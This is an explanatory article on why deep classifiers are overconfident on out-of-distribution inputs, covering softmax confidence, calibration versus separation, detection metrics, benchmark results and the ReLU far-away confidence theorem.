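# Overconfidence of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

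## What does it mean for a network to be overconfident on an out-of-distribution input?

Neural networks are often overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. A network that sorts inputs into categories returns a probability with its answer, and that probability is often high even when the input fits none of the categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91% for the digit it chose. This matters because a system built around such a network needs to notice inputs it cannot handle, so that it can decline them or pass them to a person, and the obvious way to notice them is to check the probability.

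### From input to confidence

Suppose that someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and on nothing else. A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers transform those values, and the last hidden layer produces a vector $h$ of activations, typically several hundred numbers or more. These are the *features*. From them the output layer computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, as a weighted sum: $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The *softmax* function then turns the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

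$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. If a photograph of a cat yields a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 95%. Language models also end in a softmax, but over a vocabulary of word fragments instead of classes.

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one over the classes in the training set. If those classes are "cat" and "dog", they split all the probability between them, and "none of these" gets none because it has no logit. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed-world assumption, meaning that every input is assumed to belong to one of the predefined classes. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this normalisation is reasonable only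 if the classes cover every possibility.

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so it discards their overall level, which may be useful information. Suppose a photograph of a fox produces logits of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", while one of an airplane produces −3 and −1. The airplane's scores are low for both classes, but the difference is 2 in both cases, so the network classifies both photographs as "dog" with 88% confidence.

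The exponentials in the softmax worsen the problem by turning modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 4 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 98%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a softmax therefore rarely spreads its probability evenly over the classes, even for an input unrelated to any of them.

One could drop the normalisation and give each class its own yes-or-no probability through a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The wireless paper does this, and rejects a signal when no class scores above a threshold. With the logits above, the airplane would get 5% for "cat" and 27% for "dog", so a threshold of 50% would reject it. The fox would still be accepted as a dog, at 95%. Training on cats and dogs also doesn't ensure that an airplane will produce low logits.

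### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, earlier work had never formally defined *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The paper defines a distribution as OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, such as 99%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Its example is a photograph of a car, relative to a dataset of animals.

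The definition applies to distributions, so calling a single photograph OOD is shorthand for saying that it comes from an OOD distribution. These distributions are over pairs of an input and its label. A fox that could pass for a small reddish dog is still OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier, because the pair "this image, fox" never occurs in the training distribution. But a detector gets only the image, which may look quite ordinary.

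An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under *semantic shift*, it belongs to a class that was not in the training data, as with the fox or the airplane. Under *covariate shift*, it belongs to a familiar class but looks different, as with a badly blurred dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes covariate shift as a change in the probability of each kind of image that leaves the correct label for any given image the same, and semantic shift as the introduction of classes that had zero probability in training.

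Researchers disagree about whether a heavily blurred image of a dog is OOD. Read literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition would make a large collection of such images OOD if the training set had nothing like them. Yet they count these images as in-distribution (ID), because a classifier ought to recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) does the same and gives OOD detectors the sole task of finding semantic shift. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), use OOD more broadly and include even dogs of a breed missing from the training set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), Cai, Jiang and colleagues make the answer depend on the task. The same familiar object from an unfamiliar source is ID if the task is to spot new classes and OOD if the task is to spot new sources. That seems right, and it means that we can't tell whether a detector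 has made a mistake on the blurred dog without knowing what its user wanted it to detect. Most image benchmarks test for semantic shift, so OOD usually means semantic shift below, and covariate shift is named explicitly.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how much they resemble the training data. The fox is *near-OOD* because it is a furry four-legged animal in a setting where people might photograph dogs, while the airplane is *far-OOD*. COOkeD describes near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing strongly in appearance. However, benchmarks sometimes sort their datasets only by how hard the inputs are to detect.

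### Two ways for confidence to fail

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the standard example of a classifier that labels 100 images "dog" with 80% confidence each. If the classifier is calibrated, 80 of those images should be dogs. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions it contains.

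The cat-and-dog classifier has zero accuracy on foxes because both of its possible answers are wrong. To be calibrated on foxes, it would need a confidence of 0%, but its confidence is the larger of two probabilities that add up to one, so it can't be below 50%. The classifier is therefore always overconfident on foxes by at least 50 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, this minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points, and any overconfidence above it comes from what the network learned.

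For catching foxes, though, the order of the confidences matters more than their absolute level. If a classifier reliably gives foxes lower confidence than cats and dogs, a threshold can tell them apart, even if all the confidences are too high. This property is called *separation*, and a classifier can have either separation or calibration without the other. In an invented example, two classifiers are given the same six pets and four foxes, and both label every pet correctly.

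| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each of the six pets | 99% | 60% |
| Confidence on each of the four foxes | 95% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 97.4% | 60% |
| Accuracy over all ten | 60% | 60% |
| Can a threshold separate pets from foxes? | Yes, at 97% | No |

Classifier A is badly calibrated, but a threshold on its confidence separates pets from foxes perfectly. Classifier B always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so it has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for finding a fox. Valdenegro-Toro lists this constant confidence among the degenerate cases of calibration, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses the same construction to show that zero calibration error is compatible with a completely uninformative confidence. B's calibration also depends on the mix of pets and foxes. With nine pets and one fox, its accuracy would be 90% against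 a confidence of 60%, whereas A's threshold would work exactly as before.

A's fault is, in principle, easier to fix. Someone who knew the scores A gives foxes could relabel the scale, turning 99% into 100% and 95% into 0%, and A would then be perfectly calibrated. Relabelling keeps the order of the scores, so it does not change separation, and it cannot help B, whose scores are all tied. But the person deploying a classifier seldom has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs to fit the new scale to.

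The best-known recalibration method, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax. This preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more, because the division changes how much each losing class affects the confidence. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this effect to push the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs further apart.

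Calibration error can also be low when the classifier misclassifies every fox, if foxes are rare. For example, if a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 990 pets and gives 99% confidence to its prediction for each of 10 foxes, its calibration error over all 1,000 inputs is at most about one percentage point.

### Measuring separation

A detector assigns each input a score and accepts the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this baseline, called *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). Here are ten more invented confidences from the cat-and-dog classifier, in descending order, with the blurred dog counted as ID.

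| Photograph | Confidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | ID |
| Dog | 0.97 | ID |
| Cat | 0.96 | ID |
| Fox | 0.95 | OOD |
| Dog | 0.90 | ID |
| Fox | 0.88 | OOD |
| Fox | 0.81 | OOD |
| Blurred dog | 0.72 | ID |
| Airplane | 0.66 | OOD |
| Airplane | 0.58 | OOD |

*AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn ID input has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

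Five ID and five OOD photographs make 25 ID-OOD pairs. The three top-scoring pets each score higher than all five OOD photographs, the dog at 0.90 scores higher than four, and the blurred dog scores higher than only the two airplanes. The ID photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. The AUROC is 100% against the airplanes alone and 73% (11 of 15 pairs) against the foxes alone. These scores are made up to follow a plausible pattern, and whether a real network is less confident on an airplane than on a fox would have to be tested.

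*FPR@95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five pets, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to the blurred dog's 0.72. All three foxes then pass and both airplanes fail, so the FPR@95 is 60%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives about 95%.

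Both results depend heavily on whether the blurred dog counts as in-distribution. A stricter owner might move it to the OOD group, which would raise AUROC to 96% (23 of 24 pairs) and lower FPR@95 to 17% (one in six) without changing the network or its scores.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it is a poor guide to performance at the threshold somebody picks. In a test on synthetic graphs that contained a new class, Cai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 61.1% for one detector, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the in-distribution nodes, the same detector also accepted 91.6% of the out-of-distribution nodes.

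Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and that FPR@95 is 60%. The detector flags 40 of the OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in thirteen flagged inputs is OOD. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

Papers also differ in which group they call "positive." Liang and colleagues used the term for ID inputs, so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. Others call OOD inputs positive, so the threshold must catch 95% of OOD inputs, and a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. On the ten photographs above,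 the second definition gives a false positive rate of 40% instead of 60%. Catching every fox and airplane requires flagging every photograph with a score up to 0.95, including the dog at 0.90 and the blurred dog.

Papers still disagree on what FPR@95 measures. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted OOD inputs, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD samples positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is classified correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on which group is called positive, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. FPR@95 does depend on this choice, so from here on it means the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold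 that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

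## How confident are classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, and does confidence still give those inputs away?

Classifiers often assign 70% to more than 90% confidence to inputs that belong to none of their classes. They are usually even more confident on familiar inputs, so a confidence threshold can catch many of the unfamiliar ones. This works well for unfamiliar inputs that get low confidence, but poorly for those similar enough to the training data to get high confidence.

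### Images bred for high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave the best-known early demonstration of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that a classifier would label confidently. The algorithm mutated images at random and kept, for each class, the image that the classifier had given the highest probability for that class. They ran it on LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both were standard networks at the time.

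The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but when the algorithm mutated each pixel separately, it produced something like television static. Within 50 generations, LeNet labelled such images as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. A second version built images out of symmetric and repeating patterns, which raised AlexNet's median to 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as on real photographs. These images often contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", but people would not have recognised the object without knowing the label.

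The explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favoured is that a classifier learns boundaries between classes and doesn't learn where the training data lie. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the region on the "baseball" side of every boundary can be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a very high probability without looking like a baseball. (A later theorem makes a version of this precise for one common class of networks.)

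They also tried two remedies. First, they added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained, and ran the search again. This cut the median confidence from 88% to 12% for ImageNet. It did not help for MNIST, where the search still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. Second, they averaged the outputs of three networks with different architectures, but the search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

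These results show that a deliberate search can find nonsense images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Because the search selected images for their confidence, the results provide little evidence of how often this would happen without such a search. Measuring that requires testing inputs that nobody has optimised.

### The maximum softmax probability detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel did this two years later, and asked whether confidence could still serve as a warning. Their MSP baseline takes very little work to deploy:

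1. Run the classifier on a held-out set of in-distribution inputs and record its confidence on each.
2. Choose a threshold that accepts the desired share of them, such as 95%.
3. In use, flag every input whose confidence falls below the threshold.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out digits get less than 97% confidence. The threshold is then 97%, so the method flags an image of noise that gets 91% confidence, even though that is high. The method needs no out-of-distribution examples and no retraining, but it also flags about 5% of ordinary inputs, most of which the classifier may well have labelled correctly.

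Hendrycks and Gimpel did not pick thresholds themselves, but reported AUROC alongside the mean confidence on the unfamiliar inputs. Their networks were small by current standards. A three-layer network read the digits, a residual network (an image network with shortcut connections between layers) sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 and 100 classes, and a recurrent network tagged each word of *Wall Street Journal* text with its part of speech. These are some of their results:

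| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
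| Newswire | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier resembles the earlier Classifier A, which was badly calibrated but still separated pets from foxes. Its 91% confidence on Gaussian noise makes no sense as a probability of being right, but the classifier gave real digits higher confidence than noise about nine times in ten. It misclassifies only 1.7% of test digits and is evidently so confident on most of them that 91% is low by comparison.

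The same level of confidence can mean different things for different classifiers. Both CIFAR networks averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian noise, yet the AUROC for detecting the noise was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies about 21% of its own test images, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 network, so it is probably less confident on familiar images too. That would leave a smaller gap between its confidence on familiar images and on noise. A threshold chosen for one network would therefore perform quite differently on the other.

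### Why the weblogs slip through

The detector did little better than guessing on weblogs. The tagger's mean confidence was 93% on weblog words, compared with 71% on the newswire words it mistagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they mark the weblog examples as "atypically close to the training distribution." The tagger also labels each word separately, and most weblog words presumably appear in newspapers in the same grammatical role, so there may be nothing unusual for a detector to find.

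However, if the detector is meant to prevent mistakes, I would not count all of this as failure. Parts of speech such as nouns mean the same thing in weblogs as in the tagger's training text, so this is mostly covariate shift, and much of the tagger's confidence may have been justified. Hendrycks and Gimpel report the tagger's confidence on the weblogs but not its accuracy, so we can't tell how much.

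Their speech experiments support the same conclusion. They mixed recorded noise from restaurants, trains and other places into clean speech. The noise more than doubled one speech recogniser's transcription errors, and its confidence separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. A second network's error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and its AUROC on the same kinds of noise ranged from 68% to 94%. The two networks differed in other respects too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the results fit the view that MSP detects inputs that confuse the classifier, and that unfamiliar inputs don't always confuse it.

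The second network also had an extra component, called an abnormality module, which was trained to distinguish clean speech from speech with artificial noise. It used the network's internal activations and an attempted reconstruction of the input. The module scored 95% to 100% on the recorded noises, which were of different types from those in its training. The information needed to spot the noise was therefore available, but the softmax confidence had lost much of it. The comparison somewhat favours the module, because only the module had been trained on noisy examples.

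### How calibration decays as the shift grows

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared familiar inputs with plainly different ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied inputs in between. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on test photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so they could measure accuracy and calibration at every level. Both got worse as the distortion increased, for every method they tried.

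The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, across all distorted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
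| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helps here, but less so as the images become more distorted. It divides the logits by a constant chosen on undistorted images, and a constant that corrects the overconfidence on those is too small for heavily distorted ones. In a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the input data and found that temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

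The ensembles did best on images. Each averaged the probabilities from ten networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If one gives "cat" 99% and another gives "dog" 99%, the average is about 50% for each. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the width of a single network brought no comparable gain, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. On the advertising data, though, the ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0 points, no better than a single network's.

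Ensembles also remained overconfident when some inputs came from new classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Do newer image classifiers still do this?

When inputs shift, classifiers' accuracy still tends to fall further than their confidence. But classifiers with extensive pretraining now often start out less confident, so this does less damage to their calibration.

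Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure. The older models' calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on ImageNet-V2, which is the familiar pattern. The newer models' error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

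The newer models were underconfident on the original test set, so a shift can shrink the gap between their accuracy and confidence. Suppose a model is 86% accurate and 77% confident, a gap of 9 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 76% and its confidence to 72%, the gap shrinks to 4 points, even though confidence fell by only half as much as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues explain their result this way, and add that confidence drifted less, relative to accuracy, in the newer models than in the older ones. So part of the improvement is real, and part comes from the initial underconfidence offsetting the fact that confidence falls too little under shift.

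Temperature scaling on ordinary images can worsen calibration on distorted ones, because it removes the initial underconfidence that offsets the overconfidence caused by distortion. For EVA at the two highest levels of distortion, calibration error was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and found that calibration error again grew as distortions made the models less accurate. They conclude that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from the networks' design.

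An experiment in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* supports them on this point. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers from scratch to recognise 25 broad categories, such as "dog" and "fungus", using 383 subtypes, then tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. For example, "dog" is still the correct label for a dog whose breed was missing from the training set. A small ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its mean confidence fell only from 95% to 87%. Results were similar for a ResNet-50, a widely used older network, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 61% and mean confidence from 93% to 82%.

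Confidence gave less warning of unfamiliar subtypes than of distorted images. Su and colleagues distorted photographs of familiar subtypes until the ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four datasets, its confidence fell by 17.3 points on the distorted photographs but only 9.9 on the unfamiliar subtypes. Apparently, a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar fungus often contains enough detail for the classifier to match it to a category.

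MSP is poor at telling new subtypes from familiar ones in these datasets. For the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 72% to 74% on three of them and 56% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs where the new subtypes are species missing from the training data. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar inputs, MSP detected 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on the first three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. These rates correspond to an FPR@95 of between 84% and 94%, where guessing would give 95%.

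Classifiers were most overconfident on new subtypes of categories that had few subtypes in training, but stayed well calibrated on "dog", which had 117. Pretraining also helped. When Su and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, the gap in calibration error between unfamiliar and familiar subtypes shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points, which is still large.

Pretraining also reduces miscalibration in more varied tests, but doesn't eliminate it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or wildlife cameras in new locations. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks with broad pretraining) were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. The best results came from ensembles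 of these fine-tuned models, with each member calibrated before averaging. They also found that better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on ordinary data.

Pretraining also affects calibration, and data closer to the task isn't always better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images with three kinds of corruption, each at five levels. In all 15 cases, models pretrained on satellite images had a higher calibration error than general-purpose ones and tended to be overconfident. The paper cautions that other differences between the models could explain this.

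CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, so it can accept new classes without retraining. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP is well calibrated before any tuning. Prompt tuning, which adapts the text that goes with the class names to a particular set of classes, makes CLIP overconfident on classes outside that set.

### Models that answer in words

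Models that take images and reply in text have two kinds of confidence. One is the probability they assign to the words in an answer, which corresponds to a classifier's softmax confidence. The other is the confidence they state in their replies when asked how sure they are.

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted the text, images and sound given to four models and asked them to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The share of wrong answers with a "high" rating rose from 17% on clean inputs to 32% on corrupted ones, and the mean calibration error rose from 5.8 to 10.5 points.

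In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models, including Google's Gemini 2.5, on contradictory rather than noisy evidence. The models first answered a question about a video, a sound and a text that all concerned the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replaced all three with material about other things. Human annotators judged that abstaining, which was one of the options, was now the right response in about 98% of cases. The models' mean confidence in their chosen option still stayed between roughly 60% and 100%. Those averages include correct abstentions, but VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 gave the right response less than 20% of the time when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning made overconfidence worse.

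Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with word probability on the same answers. Two models of about two billion parameters each were tested on 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% under every condition, whatever its accuracy. The probability of its words was more useful. Under strong glare, it had an AUROC of 91%, against 69% for stated confidence. These figures measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Only 13 answers were wrong under strong glare, and only one on clean images, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

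The result for very dark images is based on many more errors. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its word probability by 6. The AUROC of the word probability dropped to 62%, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. The other model, SmolVLM, also failed on very dark images. Ferdous therefore recommends checking an image's brightness and quality before it reaches the model, since a threshold on the model's confidence would let most of these errors through.

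## Why can confidence rise as inputs move away from the training data?

In many networks, scaling an input up far enough widens the gaps between its logits without limit, and the softmax turns wide gaps into near-certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a common class of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. On real photographs and text, however, confidence more often falls as inputs become less similar to the training data. Scaling an input up and making it less similar both move it away from the training data, but they tend to have opposite effects on its logits.

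### The theorem for ReLU networks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that classifiers learn only the boundaries between classes. Hein and colleagues made this idea precise in a theorem about networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem also allows convolutions, shortcut connections and the usual kinds of pooling, so it covers many image classifiers.

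Take an input $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a factor $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, the network's confidence on the scaled input tends to 100% as the factor grows:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof has four steps.

1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its value) or off (giving zero). As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a chain of linear steps, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus an offset, $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own weights and offsets. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
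2. The scaled inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a ray that starts at the all-zero input. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave a region and come back to it later. It has only finitely many regions to cross, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$. The offsets stay fixed while the first part grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ therefore pulls ahead of every other class, by a margin that grows without limit.
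4. The confidence in that class is $1/(1 + \sum e^{-\text{gap}})$, summed over the other classes. As every gap grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ within a region. If the two leading classes did, the gap between their logits would never grow, and the confidence would level off. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. A constant output is possible in principle. If every ReLU in the last hidden layer is off throughout a region, the logits there equal the output layer's offsets and stay the same as the input moves further out.

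In an invented example with three classes, the input is already in the last region of its ray. In the first case, the offsets are zero and the logits start at 2, 1.5 and 1. In the second, the middle class has an offset of 3, so the logits start at 2, 4.5 and 1.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Confidence, zero offsets | Confidence, offset of 3 on the middle class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
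| 5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |

Confidence rises throughout when the offsets are zero. With the offset, it falls until the first two classes tie at a factor of 6, then rises again as the network assigns more probability to a different class. The theorem determines only the limit of confidence, so confidence can still fall over long stretches as the input moves away.

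### Why temperature scaling cannot help

If temperature scaling divides the logits 20, 15 and 10 by 10, they become 2, 1.5 and 1, and the confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.51. But an input ten times further out has logits of 200, 150 and 100, so its confidence after the division is still 0.993. Dividing by any fixed constant therefore only increases the distance at which the network becomes overconfident.

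A confidence threshold also fails, because inputs scaled far enough will pass any threshold below 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That holds for confidence but seems too strong for logits. Logits of 200, 150 and 100 would be very unusual compared with those the network produces on its training data, and a detector could check for that.

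Not every classifier behaves this way. A *radial basis function* network computes each logit by comparing the input with the training inputs $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each term fades as the input moves away from $x_l$. Far from all the training data, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. In their second theorem, Hein and colleagues worked out how far is enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

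$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 brings every probability to between 9% and 11%. Making $A$ a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.4.

### Do real inputs ever get that far?

Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling their networks needed to reach 99.9% confidence by increasing the scaling factor on each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise. SVHN, in the table, is a dataset of house-number photographs.

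| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Scaled noise above 95% confidence after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on noise raised its median factor to 45.3, but did not remove the effect.

These factors are modest, but most of the scaled inputs aren't valid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes inputs can be scaled without limit, so it doesn't guarantee high confidence within that range. Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back into the range, and nearly all of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence (second row of the table). At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, producing a very bright image that few cameras would capture.

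Many newer networks also use *layer normalisation*, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If all the entries double, their mean and standard deviation double too, so the result does not change. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 100%. Batch normalisation, which is common in older image networks, bounds the logits on the training data but not necessarily on a distant test input.

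*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses neural tangent kernel theory to prove a related result for networks that predict a number. The theory treats the average output of an infinitely wide trained network as a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. In ReLU networks without normalisation, this similarity grows with the size of the input, and for some training sets the average output grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network caps the similarity, and therefore the average output, for every training set.

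Their experiments on ordinary networks with two hidden layers support this. Beyond the training range, networks without normalisation continued the trend they had learned at its edge, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off. In one test, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. The normalised networks explained 50% of the variation and the standard network 31%, although both kinds had done about equally well on small proteins.

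Layer normalisation bounds the logit gap, which stops confidence from rising indefinitely, but confidence may still level off at a very high value. With two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

### Why confidence often falls instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tend to drift towards a constant as realistic shifts from the training data grow. This constant is often close to what they call the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer a network could give without seeing its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each, so confidence falls as predictions drift towards it.

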